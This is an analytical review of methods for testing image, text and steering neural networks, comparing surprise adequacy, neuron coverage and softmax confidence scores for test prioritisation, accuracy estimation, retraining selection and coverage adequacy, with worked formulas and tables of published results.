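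Two other scores use the same probabilities. One is 1 minus the margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities). The other is entropy, the sum of −p × log p over the classes. The table shows all four scores for a network with three classes.

| Probabilities | 1 − highest | DeepGini | 1 − margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
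| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

All four scores rank the first input as the safest, but they rank the third differently. For that input, the network gives two classes similar probabilities and the other class little or no probability. The highest probability and the margin rank it as riskier than the second input, whereas DeepGini and entropy rank it as safer. With only two classes, the four scores always give the same order, because each depends only on the higher probability.

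None of them needs the training data, a choice of layer or any activation traces. They do need a network that outputs class probabilities.

### How to score an ordering

Studies of test prioritisation often use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which rises as the errors move towards the front of the list. The name comes from ordinary software testing, and here each wrong prediction counts as a separate fault. If k of n inputs are wrong and they stand at positions o₁ to o_k:

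APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k) ÷ (k × n) + 1 ÷ (2n)

If a list of ten inputs has two wrong predictions, at positions 1 and 4, its APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.8. Random order gives 0.5 on average.

The best possible APFD is 1 − k/(2n), which is less than 1 because the errors can't all be first. It is 0.9 in the example and 0.85 for a network that gets 30% of its inputs wrong, so scores for networks with different accuracies are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues rescale APFD so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1, which makes it the same as ROC-AUC. In the example, the rescaled score is (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875. The ROC-AUC is also 0.875, because the wrong prediction comes first in 14 of the 16 pairs of a wrong and a right prediction.

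On the MNIST test images, Feng and colleagues reported a rescaled APFD of 0.984 for DeepGini. Likelihood-based and distance-based surprise coverage (LSC and DSC) both scored 0.658, and neuron coverage scored 0.638 or 0.385, depending on the threshold. DeepGini took less than half a second, while DSC took almost 20 minutes. With adversarial examples added, DeepGini's score rose to 0.991 and the surprise measures' scores fell to about 0.5.

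However, this comparison used surprise coverage instead of the surprise values. For LSC, 220 images filled every interval the test set could reach, which left the other 9,780 tied.

The way the program broke ties may also have affected the results. For top-1 neuron coverage, 86 images reached the maximum, so a random order for the rest should have given a score near 0.5. The reported score was 0.023, which means nearly all the errors came at the very end. The program probably kept tied images in a fixed order, which would make the low scores of the coverage measures hard to interpret.

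### A larger comparison

Weiss and Tonella repeated the study with new code and fixed several of these problems. They ranked inputs by their raw surprise values as well as by surprise coverage, and compared DeepGini with 38 other methods. They trained 100 networks for each of four datasets so that the result would not depend on one lucky training run.

They also replaced the adversarial examples with corrupted images. Most attacks change an image only until a wrong class becomes slightly more probable than the correct one. The correct class then keeps a fairly high probability, which is the pattern DeepGini detects. Corruptions such as blur or noise don't depend on the network, so they give no method this advantage.

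The table gives the mean APFD in percent on three image collections. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes. "Mixed" sets contain the ordinary test images and an equal number of corrupted ones. Brackets show a coverage measure's setting, if it has one. The last column gives the average time for one MNIST test set.

| Score | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, mixed | Fashion, ordinary | Fashion, mixed | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, mixed | Time |
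|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 1 s |
| 1 − margin | 98.2 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 1 s |
| Dropout | 97.4 | 90.6 | 83.7 | 73.1 | – | – | 221 s |
| DSA | 92.5 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 1,060 s |
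| MDSA | 89.9 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60 s |
| LSA | 87.5 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 49.8 | 47.3 | 152 s |
| Multimodal LSA | 89.6 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 107 s |
| Multimodal MDSA | 79.9 | 66.3 | 56.2 | 63.9 | 51.4 | 48.9 | 134 s |
| SNAC | 51.3 | 70.4 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 37 s |
| NBC | 54.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 43 s |
| NC (0.75) | 38.6 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 11 s |
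| KMNC (k = 2) | 41.0 | 29.8 | 49.5 | 40.1 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 39 s |

The four scores based on softmax predicted errors better than every surprise variant on all six test sets, and also on the fourth dataset, of film reviews. DSA was the best surprise variant throughout. On ordinary MNIST digits, DSA found errors far sooner than random order would, but on CIFAR-10, LSA was no better than random order.

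Ordering inputs by neuron coverage mostly did no better than random order and sometimes did much worse. On the mixed MNIST set, KMNC scored 29.8%, so reversing its order would have given about 70%. The score is probably this low because corrupted images push some neurons outside their training ranges, which lowers the images' KMNC.

Weiss and Tonella compared every pair of the 39 methods and multiplied each p-value by 741, the number of pairs, to guard against chance findings. The softmax scores were still clearly better than surprise and neuron coverage. The softmax scores did not differ significantly from one another, so DeepGini has no clear advantage over taking the highest probability.

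Dropout runs the network many times, here 200, with some neurons switched off at random, and counts how often the prediction changes. It had the highest scores in the table on the mixed MNIST and Fashion-MNIST sets, but did much worse than the softmax scores on the film reviews. Its gain over DeepGini was less than three percentage points on MNIST and less than one on Fashion-MNIST, and it took about 200 times the computation.

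### Corruption can pass for error

A method can score well on the mixed MNIST set without detecting errors. SNAC scored 70.4% on it, slightly more than DSA, but only 51.3% on ordinary digits, which is close to chance.

The accuracies Weiss and Tonella report explain how this can happen. Their networks classified about 99% of the ordinary digits and about 94% of the mixed set correctly, which implies an accuracy of about 88% on the corrupted digits. Most errors in the mixed set were therefore on corrupted images, although the networks classified most corrupted images correctly. A method that put all the corrupted images first, in random order, and the ordinary ones last would have an APFD of about 72%.

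SNAC and all the surprise variants scored between 65% and 71%, so on this set they may have done little more than detect corruption. DeepGini scored 87.8%, well above what detecting corruption alone could explain. On the mixed Fashion-MNIST set, detecting corruption alone would score about 66%. DSA scored 71.5%, so there it must also have detected some errors.

The choice of layer may matter a great deal, and a better layer might have raised these scores. For MNIST, the traces came from 1,600 neurons, far more than the 128 that Kim and colleagues used in 2023. But a tester would need labelled errors to find the better layer, and the softmax scores need no such search.

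### Correlation with errors

Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with more accurate classifiers (about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Fashion-MNIST). They repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment with growing sets of images but did not find the same clear pattern. Accuracy rose steadily when they added the most uncertain images first. When they added the most surprising images first, accuracy dropped at intermediate stages for LSA and in the second half for DSA.

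They also calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each score and whether the prediction was right. On CIFAR-10, its absolute value was 0.32 for the highest probability, 0.08 for LSA and 0.006 for DSA. They describe the correlations of the uncertainty scores as only moderate.

However, 0.32 is close to the maximum for this comparison. Kendall's coefficient cannot reach 1 when one of the two variables has only two values, right and wrong. With about 8% of predictions wrong, even a measure that perfectly separated wrong predictions from right ones would reach only about 0.38, unless it gave many inputs the same value. A coefficient of 0.32 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.93, while LSA's corresponds to 0.60 and DSA's to 0.51.

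The share of errors also affects the coefficient when researchers add adversarial examples. After Ma and colleagues added 5,000 FGSM examples to the CIFAR-10 test images, errors made up more than a third of the set, which raised the highest possible coefficient to about 0.69. LSA's coefficient rose from 0.08 to 0.14, but its ROC-AUC stayed at 0.60, so LSA was no better at identifying errors. The ROC-AUC for the model's highest class probability did rise, from 0.93 to 0.98, so the adversarial examples were easier to detect using confidence.

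The result for DSA is harder to accept, because a ROC-AUC of 0.51 is close to chance, but Weiss and Tonella found DSA clearly useful on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images and moderately useful on CIFAR-10. The formula that Ma and colleagues print may explain the difference. It measures the second distance from the new input, whereas the original formula measures it from the input's reference point. If they calculated DSA this way, they did not test the original measure.

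The later results do not support their suggestion that surprise and confidence are complementary, with surprise better suited to networks that are not yet well trained. In Weiss and Tonella's study, surprise did worst on the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which were the least accurate of the image classifiers at about 69%.

### Confident errors

If a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class, every softmax score ranks that input among the least likely to be misclassified. Surprise could still reveal the error if the input's activation trace differed from those of the training inputs in that class.

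How much surprise could add to DeepGini depends on how often the network is more certain of a wrong prediction than of a right one. On ordinary MNIST digits, DeepGini's APFD of 98.2% leaves little room for improvement, since the highest possible value is about 99.6%. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, its APFD of 70.9% corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.80, assuming that Weiss and Tonella did not rescale their scores. This means that in about a fifth of the pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, the network was more certain of the wrong one. DSA's ROC-AUC was lower, at about 0.66, but DSA may have correctly ordered some of the pairs that DeepGini ordered wrongly.

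A direct test would take only the inputs that a network classifies with very high confidence and check whether ranking them by surprise puts the misclassified ones first. None of these comparisons reports such a test.

The closest evidence that surprise works best where confidence fails comes from two versions of an attack. BIM-A stops altering an image once the network's prediction is wrong, while BIM-B continues well beyond that point and should therefore produce more confident errors. In one late layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Kim and colleagues tested in 2018, LSA detected BIM-B examples almost perfectly, but its ROC-AUC for BIM-A examples was only 0.52. This fits the idea, but they did not measure confidence on the same images. The result also would not carry over to determined attackers, who have found ways to evade detectors they know rely on density.

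In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to catch confident errors without using surprise. Their method, NCIP, compares the network's final predictions with those of checkpoints, which are earlier versions of the network saved during training. It treats an input as suspicious if the checkpoints' predictions for it differ, even if the finished network is confident.

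NCIP has four steps:

1. Take the last 90% of the saved checkpoints and select 30 of them.
2. For each test input, compare the class probabilities from each selected checkpoint with those from the final network, and average the differences.
3. Calculate 1 minus the final network's margin.
4. Put the two numbers on a common scale, add them, and rank the inputs by the total.

The difference in the second step is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If a checkpoint outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the final network outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0), the difference is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4.

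The name refers to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training, once the network classifies nearly all its training data correctly. The traces of each class in the last hidden layer gather around their mean, and the means of the different classes spread out evenly. The network then in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. This may also help explain why surprise adds little to confidence. If the output already depends on how close a trace is to each class, a surprise score based on the same distances will often repeat that information.

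Liu and colleagues tested NCIP on seven image and text datasets, with two networks for each. They report that NCIP beat competing methods by 1.5% to 16.6% on how early its ranking finds errors, and by 4.9% to 20.6% when a tester can check only 500 inputs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, predictions varied more between checkpoints for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones.

It is less clear that neural collapse explains the gains. The last 90% of the checkpoints includes epoch 11 of 100, which may be long before neural collapse appears. The method also selects checkpoints that differ in how evenly the classes are spread, not those with the most even spread. The benefit may instead come from comparing many versions of the network.

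Half of NCIP's score also depends on confidence. If every checkpoint makes the same error with high confidence, both halves of the score are low and the input goes to the end of the list. Surprise might catch such an error. But computing surprise requires the training data, so a tester who has the checkpoints but not the data could use only NCIP of the two.

### Shifted data

Confidence could also fail to predict errors when the data change after training. A network trained on clear photographs may become less reliable on blurred ones without its confidence falling. Surprise measures how much an input differs from the training data, so it should increase when the data change.

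In Weiss and Tonella's results, surprise never outperformed the softmax scores on the mixed sets, but it came close on Fashion-MNIST. There, DeepGini's lead over DSA fell from almost 10 percentage points on ordinary images to less than one on the mixed set. When the results are converted to ROC-AUC, DeepGini falls from about 0.90 to 0.81, while DSA stays at about 0.80. On MNIST, by contrast, DSA lost more than DeepGini did when the corrupted digits were added. On CIFAR-10, DeepGini's lead hardly changed.

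*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on test selection. Eleven used adversarial examples and eight used corrupted inputs. Only two used naturally shifted data, such as digits from a different collection, and none changed how common each class was.

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods, including LSA, DSA, DeepGini and neuron coverage, on images, text and Android apps. Half of the inputs in each shifted test set were ordinary and half were shifted. They used each method to choose 50 to 200 inputs, then counted the wrong predictions and the groups of similar errors. They found no clear change in the methods' performance from one kind of shift to another, but the methods that were best at finding errors tended to be slower.

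Surprise is unlikely to help with a change in class frequencies. In one test set, about a third of the digits in the shifted half were zeros, but each zero was ordinary, so a score computed from one image at a time should not be unusually high for any of them.

The case for surprise is stronger for networks that don't choose between classes. A steering network outputs an angle instead of class probabilities, so a tester can calculate LSA and MDSA for it, but not DSA, DeepGini, entropy or a margin. Zhang and colleagues therefore included LSA in their tests on steering networks and left out DeepGini and DSA.

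## Does surprise help choose data to label or retrain on?

Surprise helped one industrial team identify test images it didn't need to label. The evidence that surprise helps choose good images for retraining is much weaker. Kim and colleagues, who first reported a large benefit, now advise against relying on surprise alone.

### Skipping familiar road scenes

In their 2020 study with Hyundai, Kim and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the labelling needed for the network that classifies road scenes pixel by pixel. These labels are expensive because a person has to outline each object, not just name it.

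Developers usually score such a network by intersection over union (IoU). For one class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the network and the label assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If a person marks 100 pixels as lane marking, the network marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both sets, the IoU is 60 ÷ (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5.

Kim and colleagues calculated the surprise of every pixel and averaged it over the pixels of each class. An image could therefore have high surprise for lane markings but low for the road surface. Images with higher surprise for a class tended to have a lower IoU for it, so surprise could roughly predict the network's performance before anyone labelled the image.

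An average can hide a small but important area. If 10,000 road pixels have a surprise of 1 and 100 debris pixels have a surprise of 10, the average is only 1.09. Misclassifying those 100 pixels would also barely lower IoU. The two measures can therefore agree well even when both miss the object that matters most to a driver.

The reported saving of up to 50% is the share of test images that the team could have left unlabelled. They would skip the least surprising images and assume that the network handled them well enough. Fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5.

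The saving applies to labels for evaluating the network, not for training it. It also depends on how much error the team accepts, and an IoU of 0.5 is a lenient standard. In the lane-marking example, the network missed 40 of the 100 pixels. The 5% needs comparing with the share of poor results among all the images. If that share were also 5%, skipping images at random would have been just as safe.

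Kim and colleagues simulated labelling fewer images by using images that already had labels, so they could see which surprise cut-off would have worked. A team with new images would have to choose the cut-off from older data. It could then label a small random sample of the skipped images to check that the cut-off worked on the new data.

### Why a surprising sample needs weighting

A tester who labels only the surprising images can't use the model's accuracy on them to estimate its accuracy on the whole set, because these images are harder than usual. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, propose DeepEST, a sampling method that looks for errors and then corrects the accuracy estimate for the bias this search introduces.

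DeepEST starts with a random image from the data the network receives in use. It then makes about four in five picks according to a score such as surprise, and the rest at random. In the version based on DSA, once the sample includes a highly surprising image, images with higher DSA are more likely to be picked. A person labels each image as DeepEST picks it.

After each pick, DeepEST estimates the error rate as:

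estimate = (errors found before this pick + y ÷ q) ÷ N

Here y is 1 if the network got the new image wrong and 0 otherwise, q is the probability that DeepEST would pick that image at that step, and N is the number of images in the whole set. DeepEST averages the estimates from all the steps and subtracts the result from 1 to get the accuracy.

Dividing by q corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose a set has four images and the network gets only the first one wrong, so the true error rate is 25%. If the first image is surprising, it might have a 70% chance of being picked, and the others 10% each. Without weighting, the estimate from a single pick would average 70%. With weighting, the estimate is (1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 4, or about 36%, if the tester picks the first image and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.7 × 36% ≈ 25%, the true rate.

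Weighting keeps the average estimate correct even if surprise is misleading, but individual estimates can then vary widely. If the image with the error is unsurprising and has only a 10% chance of being picked, the estimate is 250% when the tester picks it and zero otherwise. The average is still 25%, but the tester would need many labels to get close to it.

The random picks limit this problem but don't remove it. In a large set, an error on an image with almost no surprise can still count about five times as much as in a random sample. With 200 labels, one such error lowers the estimated accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

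### Errors found and accuracy estimated

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five classifiers, labelling 200 images in each of 30 runs. The table gives the average number of errors found, followed in brackets by the precision of the accuracy estimate relative to random sampling. A value of 2 means half the mean squared error, and 0.5 means twice as much. The combined score is the network's confidence multiplied by 1 minus the DSA, with DSA rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

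| Network and images (accuracy) | Random | Confidence | DSA | LSA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST (99.05%) | 1.9 | 44.6 (0.81) | 30.2 (1.32) | 22.4 (2.51) | 11.9 (7.86) |
| LeNet-5, MNIST (98.68%) | 2.8 | 65.1 (0.63) | 37.6 (0.85) | 24.1 (1.71) | 24.1 (16.81) |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 (80.66%) | 37.9 | 106.1 (0.63) | 98.3 (0.21) | 38.1 (0.96) | 70.8 (2.81) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (93.59%) | 12.6 | 85.0 (0.14) | 16.8 (0.22) | 14.8 (1.04) | 24.9 (0.51) |
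| VGG16, CIFAR-100 (70.48%) | 57.3 | 131.2 (0.30) | 78.2 (0.24) | 67.5 (0.23) | 108.7 (0.69) |

The LeNet-5 results show why the weighting is necessary. DSA found 37.6 errors in 200 images. Counting every image equally would give an estimated accuracy of about 81%, but the true accuracy was 98.68%.

The confidence version of DeepEST found the most errors on all five networks, in line with the results on test prioritisation. Guerriero and colleagues say in their abstract that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods. The figure of 30 comes from the confidence version, and the surprise versions sometimes found far fewer than 5 times as many. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the DSA version found only a third more errors than random sampling.

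DSA estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling on four of the five networks. On LeNet-5, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, since 30 runs give only a rough measure of precision. On the last three, DSA's mean squared error was more than four times that of random sampling. For CN12, about 42 randomly chosen labels would have given as precise an estimate as the 200 chosen by DSA. A tester who only wants to know a network's accuracy should therefore be wary of sampling by DSA.

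The combined score worked better for estimation. It was more precise than random sampling on the first three networks and still found more errors on all five. Its precision on LeNet-5 was almost 17 times that of random sampling. Multiplying DSA by confidence may help because the only errors that both scores miss are confident errors on familiar images.

DSA did find more errors than confidence on CN5 when the tester could label more images (400 or 800). Guerriero and colleagues explain that the confidence version had already found most of the low-confidence errors and rarely picked the high-confidence ones that remained. This suggests that surprise can help find high-confidence errors, but the result comes from one network with only 95 errors.

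### The 77.5% improvement

In 2018, Kim and colleagues reported that choosing retraining images based on their surprise could improve accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This is a relative increase, from 15.60% to 27.69%, so the retrained network still got more than 70% of the adversarial examples wrong. The paper's text gives the second figure as 28.69%, but its results table gives 27.69%, which is the figure that matches a 77.5% increase.

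They divided the surprise range used for surprise coverage into four overlapping parts: the lowest quarter, the lower half, the lowest three quarters and the whole range. For each part, they picked 100 adversarial examples at random, trained the existing network on them for five more epochs (passes through the images), and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial examples from the same attack. They ran each setting 20 times.

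The 77.5% figure comes from comparing the whole range of DSA with its lowest quarter on MNIST, using the FGSM attack. The table shows the accuracy in percent for this attack in both papers. The later figures are from the 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues.

| Images chosen from | LSA, 2018 | DSA, 2018 | LSA, 2023 | DSA, 2023 | MDSA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.65 | 11.65 | 12.29 | 12.29 | 12.29 |
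| Lowest quarter | 25.81 | 15.60 | 23.37 | 24.57 | 24.16 |
| Lower half | 28.45 | 19.67 | 26.83 | 28.03 | 26.24 |
| Lowest three quarters | 29.66 | 26.37 | 28.45 | 27.67 | 27.51 |
| Whole range | 23.70 | 27.69 | 26.87 | 28.86 | 28.61 |

With LSA, the whole range gave the worst result of the four in 2018. When Kim and colleagues repeated the DSA experiment in 2023 with a new network, the relative improvement fell from 77.5% to 17%, mainly because the lowest quarter did much better than before.

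The 77.5% was also one of the largest differences among 23 combinations of network, surprise variant and attack or image alteration. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of them. If the choice of range made no difference, the whole range would be best in about six, so there may be a real tendency. But some of the margins were tiny, such as 92.56% compared with 92.55% for LSA on the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the DAVE-2 steering network, the whole range never gave the best result.

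### The widest range is close to a random sample

The experiment doesn't compare choosing by surprise with choosing at random. Sampling from the whole range is almost random, since it excludes only images with surprise values outside the chosen bounds. The other three ranges also exclude some of the more surprising images. Better results from the whole range therefore show that keeping those images in the pool helps, not that a tester should use surprise to pick from the pool.

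The results from 2023 support this interpretation. If choosing images from the whole range amounts to random sampling, LSA, DSA and MDSA should give similar results, even though they rank images differently. The three results were within two percentage points of each other for every classifier and attack.

In an anomalous pair of results from 2018, retraining on MNIST with the Carlini-Wagner attack gave 92.56% accuracy with LSA and 13.61% with DSA, although both used inputs from the whole range of surprise. Surprise can hardly explain the gap, because even inputs from the lowest quarter of the range gave 92.51% with LSA. In 2023, all three variants gave between 15% and 16%, so the earlier LSA runs probably contained an error or differed in some other way.

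Sampling from a wide range doesn't guarantee a varied set either. If 90% of the adversarial examples fall in the lowest quarter of the surprise range, about 90 of the 100 images sampled from the whole range will come from that quarter. To get variety, a tester would have to pick a few images from each interval. Every range in the experiment included the lowest quarter, so the experiment didn't include retraining on only the most surprising images.

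### What changed in 2023

In 2023, Kim and colleagues added MDSA and two more image datasets, and drew much more cautious conclusions. They report that choosing inputs from the whole range of surprise was best in 39 of 66 combinations. Their tables contain only 63 combinations, because they have no JSMA results for CIFAR-100, and the whole range was best in 36 of those. On DAVE-2, it was best in all six combinations, compared with none in 2018.

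The differences between ranges were mostly small compared with the effect of retraining itself. For the JSMA attack on MNIST, accuracy rose from 9.75% to between 73% and 76% with every range and surprise variant. A developer with 100 adversarial examples would have got nearly all of this benefit by retraining on them without calculating surprise.

Retraining did not always help. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy in 35 of the 36 results across three of the four attacks and left it unchanged in the other. In the worst case, accuracy against BIM-A examples fell from 44.36% to 39.42%. The retraining set had only 100 images, about one per class, which may have been too few to teach the network anything general. Accuracy against the fourth attack, Carlini-Wagner, rose from zero to between 26% and 30%.

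Kim and colleagues measured accuracy only on adversarial and synthetic images. Retraining for five epochs on 100 adversarial examples could make a network less accurate on ordinary images, so a developer would need to check this before using the retrained network.

They conclude that surprise alone is probably not enough to guide retraining. They argue that an input must have high surprise to be useful, but that high surprise does not guarantee that it is useful, because other inputs may matter more. Their argument that high surprise is not enough is convincing, but it is doubtful that high surprise is necessary. An image of a deer that the network mistakes for a horse can have low surprise, yet retraining on it with the correct label could teach the network to tell deer from horses.

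### Choosing new training data

Retraining on a few adversarial examples also differs from the usual task, active learning, in which a developer has a large supply of new, unlabelled data and chooses which inputs to label and add to the training set.

The Hyundai study included a test closer to this task. Kim and colleagues added road scenes to the training data, chosen for high surprise, for low surprise or at random, and varied how many they added. High-surprise images worked best for small additions, low-surprise images for medium ones and random images for large ones. They trained the network only once for each choice, so the changing order may reflect chance differences between training runs, and the results don't give developers a simple rule for choosing images.

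Weiss and Tonella ran a larger test on the four datasets from their study of prioritisation. They split each test set into two parts and used each method to select inputs from the first. They added these inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on the second part. They also retrained on randomly selected inputs to measure how much each method gains over chance. Feng and colleagues, whose study they were repeating, had not made this comparison.

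They selected inputs from ordinary data and from a mixture of ordinary and corrupted data, and tested each retrained network on both kinds. This matters because inputs that improve a network on blurred photographs may barely improve it on clear ones.

Weiss and Tonella argue that active learning and error-finding need different inputs. Active learning needs inputs that the training data represent poorly, whether or not the network currently gets them wrong. Surprise measures this more directly than confidence does, so it should be more likely to help with active learning than with prioritisation.

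Results on the three image datasets gave little support to this argument. DeepGini beat neuron coverage and surprise coverage with very few exceptions, though sometimes only narrowly. As with prioritisation, beating surprise coverage is weaker evidence about how DeepGini compares with the raw surprise values.

On film reviews, by contrast, both DSA and MDSA clearly outperformed DeepGini at choosing inputs for retraining when the data included corrupted reviews. The network classifies reviews as positive or negative, and the corruptions imitate typing errors, wrong autocorrections and badly chosen synonyms. Weiss and Tonella suggest that the different result may be due to the use of text instead of images, or to the different kind of corruption.

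Yet DeepGini had a higher APFD (68.9%) than DSA (65.2%) or MDSA (64.1%) on the test set with corrupted reviews. On this dataset, ranking inputs by DeepGini found errors sooner, but the training data selected with it was less useful.

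## Does higher coverage mean a test set finds more faults?

Comparing test sets by coverage is useful only if the set with higher coverage usually exposes more faults. Most studies have found little sign of this for neuron coverage. Likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC) is a better guide to fault detection on some networks, but only when the test sets contain deliberately altered inputs.

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and to contain more errors, whatever the extra inputs are. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of test set size on KMNC for ResNet-20, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. With 5,000 ordinary test images, KMNC was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, but adding the other 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%. Someone who tested only the adversarial examples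 would have wrongly concluded that KMNC responds to them.

Even among test sets of the same size, including adversarial examples can raise both coverage and the number of errors. The correlation between the two then reflects the share of adversarial examples in each set, which a tester who generated them already knows.

### Errors in regions already covered

Tests can't find a bug in code they never run, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questions whether anything similar is true of neural networks. Measures such as KMNC divide neurons' outputs into small regions. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while the available ordinary images were spread very sparsely across them. They suggest that earlier tools found faults by searching for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed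 little.

If errors occur in every region, a tester can find them without reaching new regions. Suppose a neuron's range is divided into ten sections and the test images reach six. An attack may find many failing images within those six, so the tester doesn't need to reach the other four to find faults. One correctly classified image in a section also doesn't show that the network can handle the other images there. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for why neuron coverage often fails to distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones.

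### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues tested the claim most directly, comparing seven measures on nine networks: six image classifiers, two steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each network and each way of altering its inputs, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs. Each set contained a random share of altered inputs, and they calculated the rank correlation between that share and coverage. They also built 500 sets of 1,000 ordinary inputs for each network and correlated coverage with the share of wrong predictions. The results changed little with sets of 100 and 500 inputs.

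For each measure, the table gives the correlation for the mixed sets, followed after the slash by the correlation for the ordinary ones. The altered inputs are Carlini-Wagner examples for the image classifiers, road scenes with blocked-out patches for the steering networks, and adversarial recordings for the speech recogniser. DSC doesn't apply to the steering networks because they have no classes.

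| Data, network (accuracy) | KMNC | SNAC | LSC | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (98.68%) | 0.27 / 0.07 | 0.38 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.12 | 0.46 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (96.07%) | 0.12 / −0.08 | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.04 / −0.02 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (91.45%) | −0.49 / 0.03 | 0.14 / −0.03 | 0.68 / −0.05 | −0.34 / 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 (71.42%) | −0.24 / −0.17 | −0.01 / 0.04 | −0.16 / −0.03 | −0.74 / −0.05 |
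| ImageNet, VGG-19 (64.73%) | 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.16 / −0.07 | −0.13 / 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (68.27%) | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.09 | −0.01 / −0.21 | −0.04 / 0.03 |
| Driving, DAVE-2 (90.34%) | −0.03 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.07 | – |
| Driving, Chauffeur (99.94%) | −0.99 / −0.06 | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | – |
| Speech commands, DeepSpeech (94.53%) | −0.51 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.11 |

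Neuron coverage did poorly even on the mixed sets. Across the 29 combinations of network and alteration, KMNC had a correlation of at least 0.4 in one and a significant negative correlation in 13. SNAC was the best of the neuron measures, with five correlations of at least 0.4 and three negative ones. On Chauffeur, a tester who chose sets with high KMNC would have had the fewest blocked scenes.

LSC had correlations above 0.4 on five of the nine networks. Its results on the steering networks are the most encouraging, because a car's camera could plausibly record the altered scenes. LSC's correlation was at least 0.96 for three of the four combinations of steering network and alteration, and 0.71 for the fourth, Chauffeur with altered lighting. SNAC had a correlation of −0.65 for DAVE-2 with altered lighting.

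Some of these results may not be independent. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the correlations for the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method match to two decimal places in 11 of 14 cases and differ by 0.01 in the other three, which is surprising for two different attacks.

LSC's success also depends on the upper bound for surprise. Chen and colleagues first set it to the highest value among all the test inputs, then lowered it to exclude the most surprising 10%. LSC's correlation fell from above 0.9 for every attack to between −0.23 and 0.08 on MNIST, and from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85 on ResNet-20. The excluded inputs were probably mostly adversarial, so sets with more adversarial examples had fewer inputs that could fill an interval. Since the upper bound is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, a tester who uses it as intended could reverse the result.

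Dividing surprise into intervals can also hide a difference in the raw values. On VGG-16, many adversarial examples had higher surprise than ordinary images, but their values were so close together that they filled only a few intervals. LSC did not reflect this difference, but comparing the average surprise of each set might have revealed it.

### Ordinary errors

None of the 61 correlations for ordinary inputs reached 0.4, and 45 were not statistically significant. LSC's highest correlation was 0.12, on the same MNIST network where it reached 0.91 with Carlini-Wagner examples. On these networks, LSC was good at detecting altered inputs but almost useless for identifying test sets with more ordinary errors.

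Chen and colleagues suggest that the correlations are low because ordinary inputs cause few errors, so the sets hardly differ. This is convincing for MNIST, where a set of 1,000 images contains about 13 errors on average. It also fits CIFAR-100, though less obviously. A set there contains about 286 errors, but random sampling would keep the error rate of most sets between 26% and 31%. In the mixed sets, by contrast, the share of adversarial examples could be anything from 0 to 100%.

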